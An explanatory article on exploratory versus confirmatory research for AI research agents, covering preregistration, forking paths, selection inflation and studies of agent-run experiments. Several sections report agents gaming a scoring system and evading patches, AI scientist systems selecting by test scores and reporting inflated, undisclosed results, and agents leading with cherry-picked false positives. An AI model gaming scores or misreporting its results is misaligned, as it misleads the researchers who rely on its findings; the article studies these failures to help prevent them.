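# Exploratory and Confirmatory Modes for AI Research Agents

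## What are exploratory and confirmatory research?

In exploratory research, each result may change the next hypothesis, method or measure. In confirmatory research, the investigator fixes the hypothesis, method, analysis and decision rule before seeing the data that will settle the question. Most scientific projects contain some of each, and methodologists have worried since the nineteenth century about the consequences of mistaking exploration for confirmation.

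The distinction now matters in practice for AI research agents, which propose, run and interpret experiments in a loop with little human direction. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described letting an agent work on the training code of a small language model for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training, as Kahn reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026). Preregistration, the main tool of confirmatory research, requires a time-stamped record of the hypothesis and the analysis plan, made before anyone sees the data. An agent cannot list all its experiments in advance if it chooses each one based on earlier results.

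### One turn of an agent's loop

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, describe such a loop. They made a single language model the only researcher on a project to design an image classifier, and it submitted about 150 training jobs in ten weeks. Each turn, the agent reads a log of its earlier experiments, proposes one change, writes down its reasons, edits the code and submits a job. When the job ends, the agent compares the score with that of the best version so far, the "champion". If the new score is higher, the new version becomes the champion. Otherwise, the agent undoes the change. Safdar and Saadeldin point out that this commit-or-discard rule amounts to greedy hill-climbing, since it keeps only changes that raise the score.

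A loop like this uses three sets of data. The model under study learns from the training data. The validation data supply the scores that the agent sees while it searches. The researchers keep the held-out data from the agent until the search is over. How people use a dataset determines which group it belongs to, whatever its name. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic let nine agents submit predictions on a test set to a scoring server as often as they liked. The agents never had the answers in their workspace, but the researchers concede that unlimited scoring in effect turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model from many random starting points, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation. *MAGNET* (2026), which describes another automated research system, gives a similar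 warning about its own loop and recommends a separate test set for final reporting.

The economist Minchul Shin built that separation into the procedure. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), Shin had agents search for better ways to combine professional forecasts of euro-area growth. The agents could edit one script but not the program that scored it, and a log recorded every attempt. Three searches, totaling 661 experiments, used data up to 2016. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches ended, then scored each winning method on them once.

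| | Error against the simple average of forecasts, search data | Same, later data |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 14% lower | 5.5% lower |
| Run 2 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| Run 3 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

Run 3 had looked better than Run 1 during the search, so the search scores did not indicate which method would fail. The later period covers only 36 quarters, including the pandemic, and Shin treats the significance tests on it as descriptive. A method can also fail on later data because the economy changed, rather than because it fitted noise in the earlier years.

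### The two modes and preregistration

The textbook chapter *Preregistration* describes a researcher as being in confirmatory mode when they make decisions before seeing the data, and in exploratory mode when they make them afterwards. It speaks of "modes" because one study can contain both. Preregistration lets outsiders check when the decisions were made. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the record needs a time stamp and has to persist in a form that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, so a private plan is not enough.

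The idea of preregistration is much older than the term. Wagenmakers, Dutilh and Sarafoglou (2018), in *The Creativity-Verification Cycle in Psychological Science*, trace it to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who wanted investigators to state a hypothesis as a question before making the observations that would test it, and to note failures as honestly as successes. The Dutch methodologist Adriaan de Groot discussed the idea in a 1956 article. Its English translators (De Groot, 2014, *The meaning of “significance” for different types of research*) think he may have been among the first psychologists to argue explicitly for preregistering experiments. Medicine adopted the idea before psychology did, and the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000.

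Psychology came to the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research through a crisis. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reported a real experiment in which 20 undergraduates listened to one of two songs. Those who heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" were, by their dates of birth, nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = .040). The experimenters deliberately produced this absurd result through flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data that many of their colleagues regarded as normal. Four years later, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published the results of repeating a set of earlier studies. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and their effects were about half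 as large.

Preregistration spread quickly after that. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) estimated that almost no psychologists in 2010 preregistered their studies and shared their methods and data. In December 2015 they launched AsPredicted, a website that turns the answers to eight questions into a time-stamped page, and more than 1,000 people used it in its first year. The case for preregistration rested mostly on logic, and Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) conceded in *The Preregistration Revolution* that there was not yet enough experimental evidence.

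### Why a hypothesis needs fresh data

Suppose an agent notices that a new training method helps on long documents but not on short ones. It hypothesizes that the method helps with long documents, then runs a significance test on the same scores. The test can hardly fail, because the agent took the hypothesis from those scores, and they would fit it just as well if the pattern were an accident of this sample. Nosek and colleagues call this circular reasoning. The scores still describe what happened in this sample, and they may justify devoting more computing time to the idea.

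What the agent loses is the ordinary meaning of the p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis (usually, that there is no effect) is true. To calculate it, one has to know what the investigator would have done with other data, since other data might have led to another test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, set this out in symbols. Let $y$ be the data, $T$ the test statistic and $\varphi$ the whole bundle of choices about exclusions, measures and comparisons. Then:

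- In a preregistered test the investigator computes $T(y;\varphi)$, with $\varphi$ settled beforehand.
- On a forking path the investigator also computes one test, but the data influenced the choices, so the test is $T(y;\varphi(y))$.
- In fishing, the investigator computes $T(y;\varphi_j)$ for many values of $j$ and reports the best.

Gelman and Loken argue that forking paths, where the choice of test depends on the data, make p-values unreliable even without fishing, though researchers told that their p-values are unreliable tend to hear an accusation of fishing. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a math problem when its wording concerns health care or the military. The theory predicts some interaction between party and wording. If the pattern appears only among men, a researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among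 women, that women may be more sensitive to context. Either way, the researcher runs one sensible test and can truthfully say so, but the p-value is still unreliable because different data would have led to a different test. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, makes the same argument to researchers who object that they made only one comparison, and adds that a single preregistered comparison is not his preferred remedy.

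These arguments concern human researchers, but the statistical one also applies to research agents. It doesn't depend on misremembered predictions or career incentives, which have no obvious counterpart in a machine. A research agent is designed to choose its next experiment based on earlier scores, which is exactly the dependence on data that $\varphi(y)$ describes. A commit-or-discard rule adds fishing, because it keeps the best score. A complete log such as Shin's helps a statistician count the experiments the agent ran, but it doesn't record those the agent would have run if the scores had been different.

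Cost matters here too. Vaccaro, writing about experiments that people run on AI models, observes that paying human participants used to limit how many variants anyone could try. Another run with a model takes seconds and costs pennies. She tested whether models show anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion from a defensible setup. An agent that runs its own experiments can rerun them just as cheaply, and without a person watching.

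### Two worked examples

Suppose an agent tests 20 changes to a training method and none of them has any effect. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the tests are independent. The chance that all 20 correctly find nothing is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. So the chance of at least one "significant" result is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

With 150 such tests, the chance of at least one false positive rises above 99.9%. False positives can also become likely within a single experiment. Simmons and colleagues simulated an experiment with no real effect in which the researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add participants after a first look at the data, control for gender or not, and drop one of three conditions. Using all four options raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 61%.

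Picking a winner from many scores causes a related problem, even if nobody runs a significance test. Imagine an agent that tries 150 methods, about the number of jobs in Safdar and Saadeldin's study, and suppose that every one of them has a true accuracy of 80%. The agent scores each method on 1,600 validation examples, which gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 1600}$, or one percentage point. Write the score of method $i$ as

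$$s_i = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the true accuracy, $\sigma$ is the standard error and the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The largest of 150 such draws averages about 2.6. The winner will therefore show an accuracy of about 82.6%, when it is no better than the other 149. Score it again on 1,600 new examples and the noise is new as well, with an average of zero, so the expected score falls back to 80%.

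The inflation grows slowly with the number of methods tried, from about 1.9 standard errors for the best of 20 to 3.1 for the best of 700. It is smaller when the noise in the scores is positively correlated, as it usually is when all the methods are tested on the same validation examples and tend to fail on the same hard ones. If the noise in every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of one half would reduce an inflation of 2.6 standard errors to about 1.9.

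A commit-or-discard loop makes the error hard for the agent to notice. If the agent scores those 150 equal methods one after another, the best score so far improves about 4.6 times on average after the first score ($\tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{150} \approx 4.6$), so the log looks like slow, steady progress.

Methods do differ, and some gains are too large to be luck. In Safdar and Saadeldin's study, a single early idea accounted for roughly 80% of the improvement on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The many small gains later in a search are more doubtful, because the selection effect can be as large as the improvement. How often agents go wrong in practice has to be measured.

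### Where the modes conflict, and how they alternate

Agents are useful because they react to results. Wen and colleagues found that agents did much worse when they started from a pool of specific ideas written in advance, partly because they spent computing time on ideas that they would otherwise have dropped at the first bad sign. In confirmatory mode, an agent may not react this way to the data that will decide the result. If it sees a disappointing held-out score and adjusts its method, it is now using the held-out data for validation, and the next score on those data will slightly overstate how well the method works.

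The prohibition covers only the data that will decide the test, though. Before the test, an agent may react to every validation score it gets, and Simmons and colleagues stress that preregistration leaves researchers free to run exploratory analyses as long as they label them. One project can therefore alternate between the two modes. De Groot described science as a cycle in which researchers speculate freely on old data to form a hypothesis, derive a prediction from it, and test the prediction on new data, which then become old data for the next round. Wagenmakers and colleagues argue that the strict phase makes the free phase safe, because a wild guess does little harm if it will be properly tested.

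The simplest way for an agent to separate exploratory from confirmatory research is to search on one part of the data, commit to the winning method and its analysis, and score it once on the rest. *Preregistration* describes this split as the gold standard where data are plentiful, as they are in much of machine learning, but notes that it reduces statistical power because each part is smaller than the whole. If the method fails, the agent may study the held-out data to find out why, but whatever it learns is exploratory. Testing the repaired method requires new data that the agent has not seen.

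## How often does fast agent search produce false findings?

Fast agent search has no single error rate, partly because a finding can be wrong in different ways. The agent may have picked a lucky result out of many noisy ones, as in the worked examples above. It may have gamed the measure, raising the score without improving what the score represents. Or the finding may hold for the data and models the agent worked with but not for others.

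Retesting a finding on a fresh sample of the same kind of data exposes a lucky result but may not expose gaming, because if the first sample contains a shortcut to the right answers, a second from the same source probably does too. Learning whether a finding transfers requires testing it in a new setting.

### Significant findings in data without effects

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, isolated selection by giving agents data that contained no real effects. They simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary randomized trial of an employment-support program, each with 2,000 participants. The datasets covered nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress, six and twelve months after the program. The program affected none of these outcomes, so any significant result was a false positive.

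In the prompt, the researchers told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". They invited it to compare outcomes, follow-up dates and groups of participants, and asked it to explain its choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding. A codebook specified the general method, a regression of the outcome on the treatment, and the agent chose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants and any control variables.

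Two frontier models from Anthropic and two from OpenAI did the task. If an agent had tested one hypothesis chosen in advance, about 5% of its results would have been significant.

| Model | Reports that led with a significant finding | Of these, openings with no concrete reason for doubt | Both, as a share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 31% | 23% |
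| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 70% | 62% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 85% | 83% |

The last column, the product of the two before it, is the fairer measure of how often an agent would mislead a careful reader, because the prompt asked for exploration and some reports led with a lucky result but immediately warned that it could be chance. In that column, the rate of false findings ranges from about a fifth to more than four fifths. Software that collected only the reported p-values would miss those warnings, so the higher rates in the first column would apply.

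The regressions worked properly. Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that GPT-6-Luna had written for this trial and ran them on new datasets that contained no effect. The programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. Selection accounts for the rest of the false findings, and a single run on new data would have removed nearly all of those.

Nine outcomes at two dates allow 18 simple comparisons. If these were independent, at least one would be significant in about 60% of datasets ($1 - 0.95^{18}$). Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests, but subgroups and control variables add many more comparisons. In the reports that led with a significant finding, the median number of tests stated was 90 for GPT-6-Luna and 378 for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus apparently searched more widely than the other models and was still the least likely to lead with a false positive, so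 its lower rate came from which results it reported.

Simulated data might make the agent behave unusually, so the researchers also used data from three published economics experiments. They reshuffled the real treatment in two and invented a treatment for the third, so there was no true effect to find. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result on 97% of the 102 resulting datasets.

Most research fields contain some real effects, and agents do find them. GPT-6-Luna also analyzed datasets in which the program raised employment after twelve months by 6.2 percentage points and, through employment, affected three related outcomes. Its main finding was statistically significant on all 99 usable datasets, but on 12 of them that finding was about an outcome the program had not affected. When the effect was 9.6 points, it made that mistake on one of 99 datasets.

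The false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted findings that are false, therefore depends on how many datasets contain a real effect. If half of the datasets in a field had no effect and half had the smaller effect, about 56% of GPT-6-Luna's significant findings would be false (97 + 12 out of 97 + 99). If nine in ten had the smaller effect, the share would drop to about 21%.

The wording of the request also matters. In another test, researchers gave the agents data from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of how a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage affected fast-food employment. They explicitly told the agents to lead with the most statistically compelling of the analyses they could justify. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined in 97% of its runs, explaining in one that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data would overstate the evidence. GPT-6.1-Sol never declined.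 Yet in the simulated trial, where the request for a "compelling" finding was vaguer, Sonnet led with a false positive in 74% of its reports. Perhaps it recognizes a request to select favorable results only when the request is explicit.

Selection of this kind is hard to spot in a finished analysis. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna chose a given measure of employment at least twice as often when that measure produced the most significant result. But GPT-6.1-Sol reviewed the analyses and found no major errors in 98.5% of them. Each analysis was a reasonable way to study the question, and a reviewer who sees only one cannot tell why the agent preferred it.

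### Why the agents' own corrections failed

The agents often corrected for multiple testing without being asked. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for every significant finding they led with, Claude Opus 5.5 for 96%, and GPT-6-Luna for 58%. But none ever returned the corrected value as its finding's p-value, and only 7% to 25% of these reports gave the corrected value in their opening lines.

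The corrections would have been invalid even at the top of the report. The Bonferroni correction multiplies a p-value by the number of tests, and a refinement called the Holm correction does the same to the smallest p-value. Both methods assume that the investigator chose the list of tests before seeing the data, and that the list includes every analysis the agent might have reported if the data had been different. The agents counted only the tests they ran, so the count depended on the data, which is the forking-paths problem again.

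Gunsilius and colleagues show that the count of tests is unstable. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications, and its Holm correction raised a p-value of 0.027 to 0.70. On random subsets of the same restaurants, it counted from 6 to 194 tests. When the researchers shuffled the state labels in the full data, it counted from 12 to 1,252. A p-value of 0.001 would remain significant after a correction for 6 tests but not after a correction for 194.

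The original list of 26 analyses was also incomplete, because at least a quarter of the runs on subsets settled on an analysis outside it. Across all those runs the agent reported 129 different analyses, so a valid list would need at least that many. Correcting for the 26 listed analyses is enough to erase the finding, and correcting for 38 raises its p-value from 0.027 to 1. Even with a complete list, the correction would control the chance of any false positive among the tests, but it wouldn't show how reliable the agent's chosen finding is.

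These corrections can also discard real effects. GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis on 49 simulated datasets with a moderate true effect. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the runs and for none in the other nine, and the effect stayed significant in 30 of the 49. The effect stayed significant in 39 when the researchers instead used a correction based on how the agent selects that analysis, which they estimated by rerunning the agent on data without an effect. Under the agent's own corrections, two datasets with nearly identical evidence could get different verdicts depending on whether it happened to apply one.

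### Selection by test score

In machine learning, an agent usually selects results by accuracy or another score rather than a p-value. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which turn a research topic into a finished paper. They found no sign that either system trained its models on test data, but both have access to test scores when choosing the most promising experiment to develop or report.

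To find out whether test scores influenced the choice, Luo and colleagues took 20 projects from each system and, from each project, selected five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment appeared to have the worst test result, and left everything else alone. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same experiment. But Agent Laboratory chose the experiment with the best validation score in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5%, and The AI Scientist v2 did so in 31.5%, down from 82%. The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst validation score in 49% of trials, which it had never done before the reversal.

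This experiment measures how the systems choose, but it gives little evidence of how inaccurate their papers are. Picking the best of five equally good methods inflates a score by about 1.2 standard errors. With the 10,000 test examples that Luo and colleagues used, that is at most 0.6 percentage points. A smaller test set would make the inflation larger. Newer models have since overtaken the ones both systems ran on, though a newer model would have the same incentive to use the test scores if its developers left them visible.

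A cruder problem in some runs was that the AI Scientist v2 evaluated its methods on a subset of the data or on new data it had generated, so its reported accuracy didn't measure what the researchers had asked for. The papers sometimes failed to disclose this. The researchers had deliberately mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, which should have limited accuracy to about 80% or 70%, but the system reported 97% or more in four of 20 runs.

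Readers would have had little chance of noticing these flaws from the papers alone. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect four kinds of flaw, some of which they had planted. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% when also given the logs and code. It caught 32% of cases of selection by test score from the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code.

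### Same estimates, different verdict

Agents do not always skew their calculations toward the answer someone wants. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agents used survey data that 73 human teams had already analyzed. Each agent completed 20 runs with a neutral prompt and 20 with an instruction to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

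That instruction barely changed the estimates. The share of estimates that significantly favored the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, with overlapping confidence intervals for both. Claude Code's conclusions changed much more. It declared the hypothesis supported in 2 of 20 neutral runs and in 18 of 20 runs with the instruction. For Codex, the count rose from 3 to 5, a difference that could easily be chance.

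This can be reconciled with the zero-effect experiment because Alizadeh and colleagues looked at all the estimates an agent produced, whereas Gunsilius and colleagues looked only at the one it put first. A neutral run of Claude Code fitted about 53 models, and about ten of them gave statistically significant results in favor of the hypothesis. The agent could therefore have written a supportive conclusion without changing its calculations.

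Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. In the neutral runs, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated what would count as support, for instance that at least four of six coefficients had to be negative and significant. With the instruction, only 8 did, and 3 runs loosened their criteria. But missing rules cannot be the whole explanation, because by the study's own counts none of the 11 neutral runs with a rule ended in support, while at least 6 of the 8 instructed runs with a rule did. Conclusions that quoted the planned rule also fell from 10 in 20 to 2 in 20, so a rule that an agent writes for itself offers little protection unless someone makes the agent apply it.

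A milder prompt, which gave the agents an anti-immigration belief but did not tell them to look for support, had no detectable effect on estimates or verdicts. Newer models also seem harder to steer this way. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which agents took on pro- or anti-immigration personas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported a significant result in its persona's direction in 22 of 37 usable runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna never did. However, GPT-6-Luna found "significant" effects in 98% of the empty datasets, so resistance to political slant evidently does not protect a model against a request for something compelling.

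### Gaming and transfer in the weak-to-strong study

The gains in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study were far too large to be luck, but they did not carry over reliably to new settings. Wen and colleagues had their agents work on a problem that stands in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than people. A small, weak model, the teacher, labels the training examples and makes many mistakes. A larger model, the student, learns from those labels. The aim is for the student to perform as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

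The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is the student's performance after training on correct labels. If the teacher has an accuracy of 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague research direction, and they shared findings and code. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers were tuning old methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

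The agents could check the test scores as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may come from selection. Wen and colleagues do not report the winning method's score on chat data that the agents had never queried. But selection among noisy scores could hardly explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

The agents also gamed the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ways around it. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still gamed the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed submissions.

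New test data did not always expose the gaming. In mathematics and coding, some methods that exploited patterns in the datasets also scored well on test questions that were harder or came from other sources, because those questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore used the chat task, which was harder to game, for the main search and kept mathematics and coding for testing whether the winning methods transferred.

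For those transfer tests, the researchers allowed changes to a method's settings but not to the method itself. The best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human baseline. A second method scored 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance in coding. It relied heavily on the student model's judgments before training, which were much weaker for code. It exploited a real property of the models and data, so its failure in coding does not necessarily mean that its original score was a fluke or a trick.

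The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the 0.97 method may never have had a production trial. The researchers suspect that their way of reading the larger model's preferences was too crude. This one inconclusive attempt shows that success on small models did not carry over easily, but it doesn't rule out an effect at scale.

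### How often agents correct themselves

Agents often treat a non-significant result as proof that no effect exists. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly on small language models, and reviewed one another's work. They made this mistake in 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) summarizes the experiment more favorably, saying that the agents produced rigorous research but still needed human guidance.

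According to Maier, 20 of the 62 agents in the first of 35 laboratories publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all and often within hours. This count excludes errors the agents missed, so it is not an error rate.

Other agents recomputed headline findings in the published work from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. This is evidence against copying errors and invented numbers, but it doesn't rule out lucky results, which would also reproduce from their own files. A guest editor at a journal that the agents had founded ran new checks by converting 276 referee criticisms into scripts and running them on the deposited data. The scripts overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases for major criticisms and 24 of 120 for minor ones. Referees had already questioned these claims, so the failure rate among all the studies was probably lower.

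Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, far below the rates of positive findings in the zero-effect experiment. This may be partly because negative results came to earn as much credit as positive ones in this community, and nobody pressed the agents for one compelling finding. However, the two experiments also differed in subject, models and length.

Agents made some corrections only after an outside prompt. An agent serving as the journal's editor read the code of three submissions and found that in each case it did not support the paper's claims. Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from the reported 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

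## How much does fixing the plan in advance slow an agent?

A confirmatory test on new data would have exposed many of these false findings, but someone has to write the plan, and the agent loses some freedom to react to its results. The test also takes computing time, uses up held-out data, and may have to wait for a reviewer. No published experiment appears to have run the same research agents with and without a preregistered test, so any estimate of the total burden has to combine evidence about these separate burdens.

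### Writing the plan

Detailed plans are hard for people to write. Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, warns economists that specifying the whole chain of analysis for every possible result can overwhelm even a committed researcher. A plan with ten yes-or-no decisions that depend on the data has to cover 1,024 combinations. Banerjee, Duflo, Olken and colleagues recommend something much shorter in *In Praise of Moderation*. They argue that filling in the registration fields of the American Economic Association's trial registry usually secures the main benefits of a plan.

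The template that Vaccaro proposes for experiments on AI models is more demanding. Researchers record the exact model version, the sampling settings, the full text of every prompt, the limits on tokens and retries, and a rule for handling refused or garbled answers. They also state the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, and disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. A person would find this tedious, but a research agent already has most of the information in its code and logs, so it could probably complete the form in minutes. *Leveraging generative AI to transform statistical analysis plan authoring in clinical trials* (2026) concerns a similar use of AI, to write the plans that drug regulators require.

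Drafting a plan with little effort could lose part of what makes it useful, though. *Why I like preregistration* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes benefits that have nothing to do with p-values. To write a plan, the researcher has to imagine a possible world, including the size of the effects and how much they vary, then simulate data from it and try out the analysis. An agent can simulate data with very little compute, and would learn before the test whether it had planned enough runs to detect the effect, which it would not learn by copying its settings into a form.

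### Lost freedom to react

The best evidence on lost flexibility comes from the development of the weak-to-strong agents. Wen and colleagues tried giving the agents a fixed workflow, in which they proposed ideas, made a plan, wrote the code, ran a quick check, did the full training run, analyzed the results and started again. The agents did worse with this workflow than without one. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, the workflow pushed them through planning and into a full training run. Without the workflow, they first designed a small experiment to test the assumption, and did the full training run only if the assumption held.

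Committing early to specific ideas also wasted computing time, because many ideas in the pool that Claude had written in advance sounded principled but didn't work. The pool had too many variations on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Further rounds of sampling and debate reduced this imbalance but didn't remove it.

Wen and colleagues made these comparisons informally. They saw the same patterns across many development runs but did not validate them at full scale or give figures for the loss. They also did not test preregistration. A prescribed workflow controls every step of a search, whereas a preregistered test can come after the search is over. The findings are a good reason not to preregister the search itself, but they provide little evidence of how much one fixed test at the end would slow an agent.

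Some advance structure helped. In a larger comparison, with nine agents in each group, agents given different, loosely worded research directions at the start improved faster and finished with a higher score than agents given none. The agents without directions soon converged on a few approaches. At least in this project, the harm came from fixing details too early.

Once the confirmatory test begins, an agent loses the freedom to repair a failing method. Wen and colleagues describe a training run that fails because the gradients, which determine how much the model changes at each step, become enormous. An agent that reads the training log can find the cause, change a setting and run the experiment again. Doing this during a confirmatory test would change the method under test, so under a strict plan the agent would have to record a failure even though the idea might be sound.

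A plan can allow for some problems of this kind. Vaccaro's template includes staged designs, in which researchers write down how they will respond to a pilot result. For example, they might commit to using harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. An agent could also state that if a run's gradients exceed a certain size, it will restart the run once at half the learning rate. It could then respond to the failures it foresaw without departing from the plan, but it couldn't improvise.

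### Computing time and held-out data

The cost in computing time depends mainly on how many findings go to a confirmatory test. If the agent tests $m$ methods, with $n$ training runs for each and $h$ hours per run, after a search of $S$ hours, the extra time as a share of the search is

$$\frac{m \times n \times h}{S}.$$

The search in the weak-to-strong study took 800 agent-hours at about $22 an hour, and each training run took less than two hours. Suppose the researchers had then frozen one winning method and trained five models with it and five with the best earlier method. At two hours each, these ten runs would have taken 20 hours, adding 2.5% to the search time and about $440 to the $18,000 bill.

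Ten runs are enough to reliably detect only a large effect. The same method gives a slightly different score each time because training starts from random values, and a small improvement can be hard to distinguish from that variation. The table shows the smallest true improvement that an ordinary t-test at the 5% level would detect four times out of five, measured in standard deviations of the scores between runs.

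| Runs (new method + old method) | Smallest improvement reliably detected | Hours | Share of an 800-hour search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5 | 2.0 standard deviations | 20 | 2.5% |
| 20 + 20 | 0.9 | 80 | 10% |
| 64 + 64 | 0.5 | 256 | 32% |

The findings that least need confirmation therefore take the fewest runs to confirm. A few runs would probably have been enough to confirm the huge gain in the weak-to-strong study, whereas the small, doubtful gains late in a search need the most.

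Testing every idea would take far more compute. If the 800 hours had covered 100 ideas at eight hours each, ten confirmatory runs for every idea would take 2,000 hours, bringing the project to 3.5 times the hours of the search alone. Confirming only the best five would take 100 hours, or 12.5% of the search. These figures assume small models. If a claim concerns a full-size model, a single confirmatory run could take more compute than the entire search on small ones.

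Holding out data makes an agent's choice among methods less accurate even before the test, because the agent can't use those data to search. Suppose a project has 3,200 labeled examples and the true accuracy of each method is about 80%. If the agent validates on all the examples, the standard error of a score is 0.7 percentage points. Setting half aside raises it to one point.

Data also get used up, because each repaired method needs a new set. In some fields, AI makes new data easy to get. For instance, a program can generate new arithmetic problems along with the correct answers. Data that depend on human judgment still take human time, and nobody can speed up the arrival of some data, such as the quarterly growth figures in Shin's forecasting study.

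### Waiting for a reviewer

With enough machines, an agent can finish ten two-hour runs in two hours by doing them in parallel, but the person who has to approve the plan and check the results may take days.

Suppose a project spends 20 days on search and two on confirmation. Confirmation takes 2 of 22 days, or 9% of the time. If the search becomes ten times faster and confirmation doesn't change, each takes two days, and confirmation is half of the project. In general, with $S$ days of search, $C$ days of confirmation and a search that becomes $k$ times faster, the share is

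$$\frac{C}{S/k + C}.$$

The whole project becomes only 5.5 times faster, going from 22 days to four. However fast the search gets, the two days of confirmation remain, so the project can never become more than 11 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Confirmation takes no longer than before, but it now accounts for half of the project's time.

An agent can avoid some of that delay by working on another question while it waits. This doesn't help when the next experiment depends on the answer, and it doesn't produce the confirmed result any sooner. The delay falls substantially only if review also gets faster.

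Much of this review never happens for studies done by people. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. Comparing a plan with a finished paper is slow, and reviewers have little time. Researchers often depart from their plans without disclosing it, and Cummins and colleagues suggest that some don't realize they have.

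RegCheck makes it easier to compare a paper with its plan. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the main outcome. The software finds the relevant passages in both, and a language model judges whether they agree. The user sees the passages word for word and can check the judgment. Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating the tool. *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans* (Clemens and Mahajan, 2026) examines the same use of AI in economics. Of the work a plan adds, language models seem most likely to speed up writing the plan and checking the paper against it, since both consist mainly of reading and comparing text.

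Other kinds of checking have already become much cheaper. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well models find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. In July 2026, one model found 99% in a test where each paper had a single error. The lowest price for finding half of the errors with a model fell about 90-fold in a year. These figures are for errors within a paper, and a model might be worse at noticing undisclosed departures from the paper's plan.

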